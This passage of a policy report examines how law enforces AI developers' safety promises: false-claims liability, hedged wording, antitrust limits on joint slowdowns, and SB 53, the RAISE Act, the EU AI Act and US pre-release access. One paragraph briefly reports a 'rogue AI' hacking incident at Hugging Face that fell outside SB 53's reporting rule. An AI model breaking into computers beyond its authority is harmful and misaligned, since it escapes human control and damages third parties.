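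Government contracts carry a further risk for a company that lies. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss. An employee who reports the lie can bring the case and keep part of the proceeds. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and another firm paid $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity terms in its contracts. If federal agencies wrote developers' safety frameworks into their contracts, an engineer who knew a test had never taken place would have a financial reason to report it.

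### "We aim to" and "we may revise"

Consider three ways in which a developer could describe the same test:

> We will test every new model for help with biological weapons before anyone outside the testing team uses it.

> We aim to test new models for serious risks before release.

> We believe our testing is among the most responsible in the industry, and we may revise it as we learn.

The first is checkable, and a developer that published it knowing that the tests weren't running would have lied about its plans. To challenge the second, a claimant would have to prove that the developer never had that aim, which is hard without internal messages. The third is mostly opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut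 it. Judges also dismiss claims over vague boasts, called puffery, reasoning that no reasonable person relies on them.

The phrase "we may revise" weakens a safety promise most when it appears in a contract, because a court may decide that a company that can change its promise whenever it likes has promised nothing. In a public framework, the phrase makes it hard to argue that a later change was deceptive, as long as the company announces the change before acting on it.

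Liability gives companies a reason to choose weaker wording. Suppose a developer expects to run its full tests before 19 of every 20 releases, and a firm promise to run them every time would attract $10 million in extra business per release. If breaking the promise would lead to $400 million in legal costs, the expected cost is $20 million per release, so the developer writes "we aim to" instead and runs the same tests. Outsiders then can't tell it apart from a developer that rarely tests. Nike reacted similarly to the 2002 ruling, deciding not to publish its corporate responsibility report for that year.

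A narrower promise reduces this problem, because a company is more willing to guarantee one named test than safety in general. Lawmakers can also protect companies that make honest mistakes. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with a framework, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### Can competitors agree to slow down?

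Joint promises between rivals carry a different legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can decide on its own to slow development, but companies that agree with each other to do so may be breaking the law, and customers who prove a violation can recover three times their losses.

Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an industry could not override that choice because it thought competition was unsafe.

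Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down. They argue that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing his proposals, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

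An agreement will probably be hard to prove. Altman's statement that "we need to pace the frontier" set no date or limit, and the later delays at Anthropic and OpenAI came at different times and for different reasons. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked the government to support a global slowdown, but courts generally protect competitors who lobby together. A public offer from Anthropic to wait 60 days if OpenAI did the same would be the clearest way to test whether OpenAI will cooperate, but it would carry much more legal risk. If OpenAI accepted, the plaintiffs would have the agreement they need, and the FTC has pursued companies for making such offers even when the rival did not accept.

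Amodei wants developers to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The standards carry much less legal risk, because industry bodies set safety standards all the time and a company that passed the tests early could still release early. A shared limit on how fast models improve looks much more like an agreement to restrict output. Under a 1984 law, companies can notify the government of a joint research venture so that they might owe only actual damages instead of triple, but that law does not protect an agreement to hold back products.

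Joint refusals to do business are risky for similar reasons. If the main cloud companies agreed to cut off any developer that failed a safety grade, the developer could call it an illegal boycott. Investors can face such claims too. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in 2024, alleging that they had jointly used their shareholdings to reduce coal production, and in 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed. Each pension fund can safely write its own policy on AI safety grades, as Connecticut did with the Sullivan grades, but funds that jointly demanded slower development could expect a similar lawsuit.

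Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, as quoted in Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption, which is true of anything companies can do separately. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, and that the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging". In other words, officials suspect the leading companies of trying to protect their position from competitors.

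Antitrust specialists also mostly oppose a special exemption, judging by the replies in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors, but they came from across the political spectrum. Several wanted guidance from agencies, including prompt business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep people safe, and wanted regulation in advance instead. A law that ordered every developer to wait would also remove most of the antitrust risk, since the companies would be obeying the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

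### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

Some of these mandates exist already, but American states have mostly left the standard to the developer.

| Regime | In force | Who sets the safety standard | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer, on topics the law lists | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer, on similar topics | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
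| European Union, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | The law, with details in a voluntary code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US early access | June 2026 | Federal officials, with no public standard | None set, but officials have used export controls |

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover certain subjects, such as how it sets thresholds, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This improves on the Seoul commitments, which require no such explanation. However, a careful developer that promises a great deal takes on more legal risk than one that promises little.

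*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before setting a standard. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices while the government checks their claims. New York and Illinois have followed California, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi's argument is good for a young field, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence.

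State officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a loss of control requires death or bodily injury, and a hack that only breaks into computers usually causes neither. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader bill in 2024. Lawmakers also removed liability provisions from SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Bonta sued under the state's general laws on unfair competition and nuisance, which reached an incident that SB 53's reporting rule had missed.

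### Laws that set the standard

The European Union's AI Act sets duties that a company can't rewrite. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). For a developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. If a breach has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, that fine adds €60 million to its expected cost, compared with $100,000 in California.

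The Commission also has a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which explains how developers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Refusing gives Meta little freedom, because it must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it complies by other means. Reagan's 1985 order treated the Sullivan Principles in much the same way, though with a far weaker penalty.

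The US government's early access to AI models began as a voluntary arrangement. A June 2026 executive order called for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the national security law publication Lawfare describes the result as licensing in practice.

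This system can delay a model more effectively than any Sullivan-style code could. But officials haven't published a standard that developers could design their tests to meet, and investors can't tell whether a model was delayed because it failed a safety test or because someone in government was displeased.

### The Pentagon's penalty for keeping a limit

A government customer can also punish a company for its self-imposed restrictions. When Anthropic refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon penalized it with a supply-chain label, and President Trump announced in February 2026 that he had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Maryland had once required companies to comply with a code to win state contracts, whereas the federal government withdrew business from Anthropic for keeping a commitment.

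Courts have disagreed on whether the Pentagon could do this. The district court that ruled for Anthropic in August also found that the government had violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If the panel's decision stands, a developer that promises to limit military use will risk losing far more than one contract.

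The Pentagon objected to limits on what a customer could do with a model, and it might not penalize a developer for running more tests before release. But Anthropic evidently sees a wider danger, since it warned investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It also expects that some customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of the Pentagon dispute, so even a final victory in court would not recover everything it lost by keeping its word.
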